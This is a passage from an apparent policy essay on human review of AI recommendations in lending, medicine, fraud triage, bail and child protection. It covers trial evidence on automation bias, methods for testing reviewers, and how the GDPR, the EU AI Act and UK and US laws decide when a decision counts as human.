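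*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI answer with cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their errors and abandoned 23 right answers.

The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. If the physicians are treated as reviewers of the AI, they corrected 34% of its errors but rejected 10% of its correct answers, which raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%. The physicians still did better with the AI than without it. The system in the trial used the model Llama 4 Scout. With GPT-5, the same system got 93% right on a larger set of such questions, which would have left the physicians fewer errors to catch.

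The other trial was more favourable to human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt collection cases in which the creditor asks the court to rule without a response from the debtor. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to check seven legal requirements in each case. For half the case reviews, a language model provided recommendations with links to the relevant passages in the court files. With these recommendations, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time.

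They also scored slightly higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the study didn't show that this advantage was statistically significant. The task may explain why their results differed from the physicians'. A student can check a cited payment date much faster than they can find it in 55 pages, but a physician who checks a source still has to judge whether it applies to the patient.

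### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may act on a mistaken warning, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are a well-known example of the second error.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft researcher's test of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 emails. Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and others worked without them.

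The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. He labelled malicious emails as safe and attached explanations that would have suited harmless messages of the same kind. Of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict, 46% missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. False warnings misled the analysts less. When Bono labelled a harmless email malicious, 54% of those with the agent judged it malicious, compared with 48% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

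Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking emails that the agent considers safe. Bono told the analysts to expect 5% of these emails to be malicious, or 50 in every 1,000. At the rates seen in the trial, analysts who see the agent's verdicts would catch 27 of those 50 but wrongly flag 133 harmless emails, so total errors would rise from 50 to 156. Review would still be worthwhile if a missed attack were more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm, ignoring the analysts' time. The trial's scoring system put the ratio at four to one, but a company that has suffered a serious breach might put it far higher.

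Citations can also make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a reviewer is poorly placed to disagree with the software when their only extra information is a persuasive source that the software chose.

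### Loan officers and AI recommendations

The most detailed recent study of lending is *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and made the final decision.

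The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans the officers approved. On average, the officers also lent more, charged less and allowed longer terms than it suggested. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, and some of the losses were large.

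The officers did better when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as whether the applicant's family would help repay the loan or why a lawsuit was less serious than it looked. They did worse when they came from the applicant's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around public holidays. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting loan quality in officers' evaluations. After that, the extra information helped more and the conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm.

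The estimated gain is less certain than these patterns. *AI-assisted Lending*, a set of discussion slides on the study, objects that nobody observed what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI. Chen and colleagues assume that the default risk would have been the same even with a different loan size, interest rate and term. They therefore don't seem to count it as a benefit when the AI would have refused a borrower who later defaulted. The sample also contains no refused applications, so it can't show how often the officers turned away good borrowers.

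A field experiment at a Chinese microlender produced a larger improvement. Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang compared loan officers with an AI model that used about 70 facts about each applicant. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Better together* (2025), 10.6% of loans defaulted when officers decided alone, 5.2% when the AI did, and 3.1% when officers also saw the AI's explanations. A lower default rate doesn't by itself mean better decisions, though, because a lender can reduce defaults by approving fewer people.

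Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu about a related experiment, suggests how officers can improve on a good model. Officers made better decisions when they overrode only the few recommendations whose stated reasons seemed inconsistent, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse. When officers were shown the model's reasons, they didn't disagree much more often, but their overrides became more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations made no significant difference on average. The results differ perhaps because experienced officers could recognise a reason that didn't fit the applicant.

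Other studies support giving people some discretion:

- In a trade credit experiment, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), half the lenders got a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Chen and colleagues report that those with the slider achieved a greater reduction in credit risk.
- *Second Opinions* uses the online lender LendingClub's random selection of borrowers for human verification. The staff's changes to interest rates predicted defaults that the algorithm had missed.
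- At a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) gave bankers the final say over AI investment advice and did not find the inefficient overrides that some people had feared.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. This is evidence against automating easy cases and leaving the hard ones to staff, as some lenders do.

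But an algorithm's advantage may not survive a shock. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) found that after the pandemic began, default rates on automated US car loans rose relative to those on loans that people had underwritten. The models had learned from data that contained nothing like the pandemic. In the formula, *e* had suddenly risen, so a reviewer who added errors in 2019 could have reduced them in 2020.

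### Claims staff and fraud analysts

There is much less evidence on insurance, and public experiments that test how claims staff use AI recommendations are hard to find. *AI-Based Claims Handling* reports that language models assessed complex claims with up to 94% accuracy, often better than human benchmarks. That result helps to estimate *e*, but *c* and *f* depend on what employees do with the output.

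Fraud research has the same gap. In their Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume that analysts stop 85% of payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of payments that a fraudster has persuaded the customer to make. They also had to assume that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. A bank would need its own measurements before relying on such figures.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a related experiment comparing human investment advisers with AI models. The human advisers endorsed 13–14% of high-risk investment schemes, while the AI models endorsed almost none. The AI models also endorsed fewer low-risk investments, 44% compared with 78% for the human advisers. People were more likely to withhold warnings when an investor pressed them for approval. A reviewer on the phone to an insistent customer could face similar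 pressure, though fraud analysts have evidence and procedures that these advisers lacked.

### Judges and child protection staff

Some of the strongest evidence against discretionary overrides comes from research on judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a US city that gave judges a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

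Measuring a judge's accuracy is difficult because nobody can see how a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

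*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an attempt to explain such a gap. Researchers gave a statistical model details from case reports, including aggravating circumstances, whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. These details helped predict the better judges' decisions but not the worse judges' decisions. The better judges may have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

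The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a fault in a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline staff the tool, which scored each case from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate the cases with the highest risk of a child being removed from home. The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to study 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

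Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged for investigation, but also 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Follow-up visits suggested that these were good choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated group whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

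Staff overruled 43% of mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, an encouraging but modest difference. A flag counted as mistaken when the score shown differed from the one the tool should have shown, which could itself be wrong about the child.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found similar independence among college admissions experts in a randomised experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* Arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on the experts' decisions. Such independence protects applicants from faulty scores, but it would also limit the benefit of accurate ones.

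### Overrides and discrimination

Human reviewers can correct a biased model or add bias of their own. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, is the most quoted evidence from lending. It found that algorithmic lenders discriminated against Black and Latino mortgage borrowers about 40% less than face-to-face lenders did in pricing, and not at all in approvals.

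The published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), reaches a narrower conclusion. For mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, interest rate gaps were similar at online and traditional lenders. Online lenders had smaller gaps only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Anyone who quotes the 40% figure should therefore mention the later result. Both versions compare different lenders, so neither tests what happens when a lender adds a human reviewer to an algorithm.

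*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender that sends an application to an employee when the model's prediction is uncertain. If the prediction is uncertain because the model's training data included few similar people, the employee may know something that justifies approval. But if the prediction leans towards approval and the employee refuses because of prejudice, the review leaves the applicant worse off.

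Uneven use of recommendations can have a similar effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright also found that the recommendations widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others.

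Pay can affect whether reviewers look for bias. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white applicants. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

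Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He says the rules require people to catch an algorithm's mistakes reliably, which they generally can't do. The rules still reassure officials and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected, then avoid responsibility for the damage by pointing to the human reviewer.

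The evidence on bail judges supports Green's premise, and the Cigna case shows how a company can defend itself by pointing to a doctor's signature. A regulator that accepts a signature as proof of safety may fail to examine the automated system closely enough.

One argument for human review is that people sometimes have information the model lacks. The Chinese loan officers learned about family support in meetings, and the hotline staff could see correct records when the tool had used wrong ones. This is a good argument for reviewing cases where such information exists, but a weaker one when the reviewer sees only the score and the data that produced it.

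Firms can also train reviewers and test them. The law students had practised on good and bad cases before the trial. In the bail study, a minority of judges improved on the algorithm, so a lender could identify the staff who do the same and let only them override. But this works only if the organisation does the testing, and Green's complaint is largely that a rule requiring review lets it skip that step.

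A hearing also has value apart from accuracy. Someone who has lost benefits or been refused a loan may want to explain what happened, question the evidence and get an answer from a person who can change the decision. They may reasonably feel that an institution owes them this even when its software is usually right, and Green's argument doesn't change that. But a hearing is different from a check by an employee whom the customer never meets, and it has much less value if the person listening can't change the result.

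Green's objection is therefore strongest when an institution cites human review as proof that an otherwise doubtful system is safe, and weaker when the institution has measured what its reviewers do or gives the customer a real chance to be heard.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers need information besides the model's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patients did. The Allegheny staff had information from the call, the administrative records and experience of deciding without a score. New employees who have always worked with a score may find it harder to notice when it is wrong.

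Reviewers also need enough time to read each file, because without it they can only sign off. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that worked with Worledge and colleagues spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen requirements in each debt case, while the trained annotators took 14. The court rejected none of 92 sampled requests for judgment on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Too little time probably isn't the only reason the court missed them.

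A better AI can reduce the effort people make, even when they have time. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. People and a very good AI can then produce worse results together than people and a mediocre AI that keeps them attentive.

Reviewers can correct a decision only if they have the authority to change it. Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides limits that authority without removing it. Staff in Allegheny County still overruled a third of the flags under this requirement, though it may have discouraged some justified overrides along with careless ones.

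The reviewer must also be able to disagree without fear of punishment. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric", meaning that employees shouldn't be penalized for the extra time it takes. The targets that naviHealth reportedly set would not meet this condition. Overriding can also expose a reviewer to more blame. Albright's results suggest that judges suffer less for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, because they can share the blame. An employer could reduce this imbalance by examining mistaken agreements as closely as mistaken overrides.

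Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right to refuse a loan or block a payment. Without it, they may grow more confident over years of reviewing without becoming more accurate.

### Testing reviewers

A firm can estimate *c* by planting errors. It takes old cases with known outcomes, replaces some of the software's correct recommendations with wrong ones, and mixes the cases into the reviewer's ordinary work. The share of planted errors that the reviewer corrects is an estimate of *c*. The firm can estimate *f* in the same test by including cases with correct recommendations and counting how many the reviewer reverses.

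An error planted to test reviewers should come with an explanation as plausible as those the software usually gives, as in Bono's trial. It should also be about as rare as real errors, because reviewers who find mistakes in every fifth file will become unusually alert. The firm must stop any planted decision before it reaches a customer.

Such tests need many cases. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of *c* is 40%, plus or minus about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 10 points. Distinguishing an *f* of 1% from 3% takes several hundred correct decisions. A firm can pool its reviewers' results to get an average sooner, but the average would hide differences like those between the bail judges. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a related point about legal disputes, where a single bad decision rarely proves that the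 reviewer deferred to the machine.

Planted errors can miss problems that nobody thought to plant, and a *blind second review* helps to find these. Another employee decides a random sample of cases using the original files, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If people who saw the recommendation agree with the software much more often than people who didn't, the recommendation is influencing them. The firm then has to find out whether that influence improves their decisions.

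The second reviewer's decision can't simply be treated as correct. When trained law students independently annotated the same cases for Worledge and colleagues, agreement was as low as 88% on one requirement, even with detailed guidelines. That much disagreement would obscure an *f* of 1% or 3%. The researchers added a third independent annotation and took the majority view. A lender or insurer could send disputed cases to a senior panel that also decides without seeing the recommendation.

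The most direct test is to randomly assign cases to be decided with or without human review, then compare the outcomes. This works best where mistakes do little harm and outcomes appear quickly. To see how refused cases would have turned out, the firm would have to approve a few of them, as FICO suggests for high-side overrides.

Human review takes staff time. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* tested its proposal for regular audits by simulating them on three public datasets. When fraud patterns did not change, software could decide 67–84% of cases, but the total review workload was still 24–46%. The two figures add up to more than 100% for each dataset, presumably because analysts also had to audit some of the cases that the software had decided.

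## What the law counts as a human decision

A reviewer who confirms every recommendation does not make decisions more accurate, but can still change which legal rules apply. European data protection law generally prohibits software from refusing a loan by itself, but has no such rule for employees. Lenders and insurers therefore have a legal reason to involve an employee, and regulators and courts have had to decide how much that employee must do.

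### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision* that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A decision is solely automated if software takes it without meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the principle to a French law of 1978 that stopped courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive extended it to other decisions in 1995.

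The article applies only to decisions about a person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, so a human reviewer's involvement can take it outside the article. Finally, it must have legal effects, such as ending a contract, or comparable ones. Refusing a loan meets this last condition, and freezing someone's account for two weeks probably does too, but holding a card payment for ten minutes probably doesn't.

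The law applies the same way whether the software follows a rule that a manager wrote or a model trained on past loans. A cutoff like the one that refused the EUR 4,000 loan would count, and so would a neural network that nobody could fully explain.

Although the text calls this a right, it works as a prohibition. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a firm can break the rule even if nobody has objected to the decision. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.) A solely automated decision is lawful only if:

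- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Lenders will often want to rely on the contract, but automation must be "necessary" for it, and a bank that once employed underwriters could employ them again. Under regulators' guidelines, a very large number of applications may make automation necessary, but not if a less intrusive method would work as well. Consent is a difficult basis too, because an applicant who can't get the loan any other way has little real choice. Authorisation by law suits fraud departments better, and the GDPR's preamble includes monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the things a law could permit.

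A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide these safeguards too. To base an automated decision on health data, a firm also needs explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest. This condition would apply to an insurer whose software refused claims based on their diagnosis codes.

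These safeguards cover only solely automated decisions. If an employee genuinely considers an application and refuses it, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest the refusal. If a glance were enough to make a decision human, a firm could remove its customers' Article 22 rights by having an employee glance at each automated result.

### How much the employee must do

The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement has to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a score without any real influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated.

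The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate, so a regulator has to judge from the firm's records. Suppose reviewers have confirmed all 5,000 refusals a model recommended. If an audit finds that 200 were wrong, the reviewers caught none of the errors, and their work would be hard to call meaningful. If the audit finds no errors, careful reviewers could have produced the same record. The regulator would then need to know whether the reviewers opened the files and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software. The Dutch authority did not face this difficulty when it fined Uber, because it found that nobody had been involved.

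### The SCHUFA ruling

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit bureau involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong.

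SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA, and she then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

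The CJEU took the conditions of Article 22 in order:

1. It gave "decision" a broad meaning, which can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. It found that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, which nobody disputed. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the hard question was whether a score is a decision.
3. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.

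The CJEU then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ couldn't demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain its own decision, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so OQ might not get an explanation of the scoring from either company.

The CJEU concluded that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court could find only one German law that might authorise the scoring, and had serious doubts about that law because it regulates how firms use scores rather than how bureaus produce them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law authorises the scoring.

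### When the lender says it decides

The bank still decides whether to lend and sets its own cutoff. If software applies that cutoff without meaningful human review, the bank must also comply with Article 22. The ruling recognizes an earlier decision by a different company, so one refused loan can involve two automated decisions.

A bureau can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 on the grounds that someone else makes the final decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank has formal authority over the loan, but the court considered real authority and found that much of it lay in the score.

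This makes the bureau's legal position depend on its clients. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level. The other refuses 40, after looking at their income and savings. The score is probably a decision when the first bank uses it, but probably not when the second does. The bureau could ask its clients to promise not to rely heavily on the score, but that would help little if low scores still led to refusals.

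The CJEU gave no figure for how strong the reliance must be. The first bank's 97% is good evidence of reliance but not proof, because the bank might have refused the same people for other reasons, such as an unpaid loan in its own records. A blind second review would also help test for reliance. If employees who can't see the score approve many of the applicants the bank refused, the score probably led to those refusals.

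It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that a lender calculates itself. The court was worried about a gap between two companies, and a lender that uses its own model can explain that model. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on two companies being involved. A regulator may not need SCHUFA for such a case, since the guidelines already treat a refusal after a token review as solely automated.

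### What a firm has to explain

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. The bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets. Yet the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy.

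An Austrian court found in 2019 that the bureau hadn't explained enough. The Vienna enforcement authority refused to enforce the ruling, so she went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court thought the bureau should give her at least her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

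The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't use either to challenge the result. The bureau couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and it had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the version it had given her.

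The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A lender could write, for example, "We would have approved this loan if your existing debts had been €3,000 lower." This is more useful than an American notice that only lists "existing debts".

However, a bureau can give this kind of answer only about the score. It may not know the bank's cutoff, and the bank doesn't know the bureau's weights, so an applicant may need answers from both to learn what would have got them the loan.

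A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer can see. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's general rule denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

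### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a firm uses an AI system for, and they apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The Act classes certain uses as "high-risk" and requires human oversight for all of them.

Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not help much, since many of the analysts in Bono's trial accepted wrong "safe" verdicts even though they knew to expect some.

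Article 26 requires firms that use the systems, such as banks, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. The firms must also monitor the systems, keep the logs and tell customers when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to carry out human oversight, who the overseer is or how to enforce it. The complaint is partly fair, because the EU AI Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload and doesn't require testing overseers with planted errors to see whether they notice mistakes. But Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, and breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

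The high-risk list covers only part of finance and insurance:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Assessing risks and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Deciding a claim on a private insurance policy | Not on that ground alone |
| Deciding, for a public authority, who gets essential benefits | Yes |

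Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to every row of the table. A bank could therefore break it by freezing an account without human review, even though its fraud model isn't high-risk. An insurer could break it in the same way by letting software refuse claims.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act also treats fixed rules differently from learned models. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A simple income cutoff would therefore fall outside the Act, and Michigan's practice of averaging wages probably would too if a European agency adopted it. A traditional scorecard is harder to classify, because people choose its structure but calculate the points from data on past borrowers.

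These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The European Commission had wanted the date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the European Parliament insisted on a fixed one. From 2 December 2027, banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing will also have to assess how it affects people's fundamental rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

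### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, firms may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matter more to insurers than to lenders.

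The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether there was any, a firm must consider how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The UK's financial regulator has no separate rules on AI and applies its existing ones. Subhajit Basu, a law professor at the University of Leeds, says in the International Bar Association's *Fintech* that firms have consistently reported being unsure how to interpret those rules for AI.

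California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test. Its rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially does so. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the output
- analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to change the decision

If nobody does all this, the business must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and generally let them opt out. In some cases, it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what people tell a bank when they apply for a loan. The test may therefore matter more to landlords and employers than to lenders.

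Colorado's 2024 law on AI decisions, as passed, covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including one about a loan or insurance, so a decision can be covered even if a human signs off on it. If a lender refuses an applicant, the applicant can get the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law treats a bank as compliant if its supervisor already applies equivalent rules on AI. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may no longer be current.

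### A ten-second confirmation

Suppose a lender's own AI model recommends refusing someone a €4,000 loan. An employee with the power to approve the loan sees the recommendation and a few figures, doesn't open the application, and confirms the refusal after ten seconds.

| Law | Does the employee's click make the decision human? | Effect on the lender and the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | The lender needs an exception. The applicant can get an explanation, contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene |
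| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Probably not | The lender may automate the refusal but must offer safeguards like those in the EU |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Makes no difference | The lender needs a competent overseer with real authority. The applicant can ask how the AI contributed |
| California, from January 2027 | No, since the employee analysed no other relevant information | The applicant has few rights under these rules if the financial data exemption applies |
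| Colorado, 2024 text | Makes no difference | The applicant can get reasons, correct data and appeal, unless the bank exemption applies |

The answers for the EU and the UK are only "probably" because ten seconds is sometimes enough. An employee can confirm in that time that an applicant is 17 and the lender serves only adults, but ten seconds is far too short to review a recommendation that rests on a disputed debt. The answer depends on whether the employee could have found a reason to disagree and would have acted on it.

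Suppose the lender gives the employee the whole file and ten minutes to read it. The decision probably then counts as human under the GDPR, so the lender no longer needs an exception. The applicant gets a better review before the refusal but loses the right under Article 22 to contest it afterwards. In the United States, Regulation B entitles an applicant to the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

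### Prohibition with exceptions or permission with safeguards

In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving Article 22 closer to the British model as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. It would also have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

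The change has not become law. Member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, dropped it in an early compromise, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The Council agreed its full position on 21 October 2026, and White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to Article 22. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Parliament still had no position of its own in late October, so final negotiations could not begin. Parliament could try to bring the change back, but for now the original article applies.

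In June, eleven business federations had asked governments to restore it. In SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), named here after its Czech signatory, they argue that a list of permitted grounds fits how modern services work and would reduce legal uncertainty. They would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Research on human review partly supports them, since adding a reviewer to accurate software often makes its decisions worse. A prohibition may also tempt firms to pay for a reviewer who provides legal cover and no other benefit.

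EDRi (2026) replies that automation could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Under a prohibition, a firm has to justify automation before using it. Safeguards that apply afterwards depend on customers objecting, and most probably don't, judging by figures from American health insurance.

The disagreement is largely about how many people would use the safeguards. Suppose software refuses 10,000 loan applications and 500 of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused applicants contest the decision and 80% of them win, the safeguards correct 20 errors and leave 480. A genuine review of every refusal that caught 40% of the errors would leave 300. But if the reviewers also approved 3% of the 9,500 applicants whom the software had rightly refused, they would add 285 bad loans, bringing the total to 585 errors. The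 applicants would be better off and the lender would probably be worse off, which helps explain why consumer groups and businesses disagree.

In practice, the two models are closer than this suggests, because a European lender that qualifies for the contract exception can also automate refusals and must then give customers much the same safeguards as a British lender. The main difference is that the European lender must first show that it needs the automation, and a regulator can act against it even if no customer has complained.

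## Who answers for a decision inside and outside the firm

Data protection law governs whether a lender may automate a refusal, and it mostly holds the company responsible. But modellers, committee members, reviewers and managers within the company will all have shaped the refusal, as will outside suppliers who have never heard of the applicant. If the refusal was a mistake, each may have contributed only a small part of it.

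### One wrongful refusal

Suppose an American bank refuses a woman a $12,000 loan. With accurate data and a sound model, her estimated probability of default would have been 5%, comfortably below the bank's cutoff of 7%. But several things happened first:

- A credit bureau put a stranger's unpaid debt on her file, which added 1.5 percentage points to the estimate.
- The bank's model overestimated the risk of people with short credit histories. This added another point and brought her to 7.5%.
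- A month earlier, the bank's credit committee had lowered the cutoff from 8% to 7%.
- A manager had set reviewers a target of 15 files an hour. The reviewer spent four minutes on hers and missed a letter explaining that the debt wasn't hers.

She would have got the loan if any one of these had gone differently. Without the stranger's debt, for example, the estimate would have been 6%. Everyone involved can therefore truthfully say that the refusal also depended on what someone else did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials.

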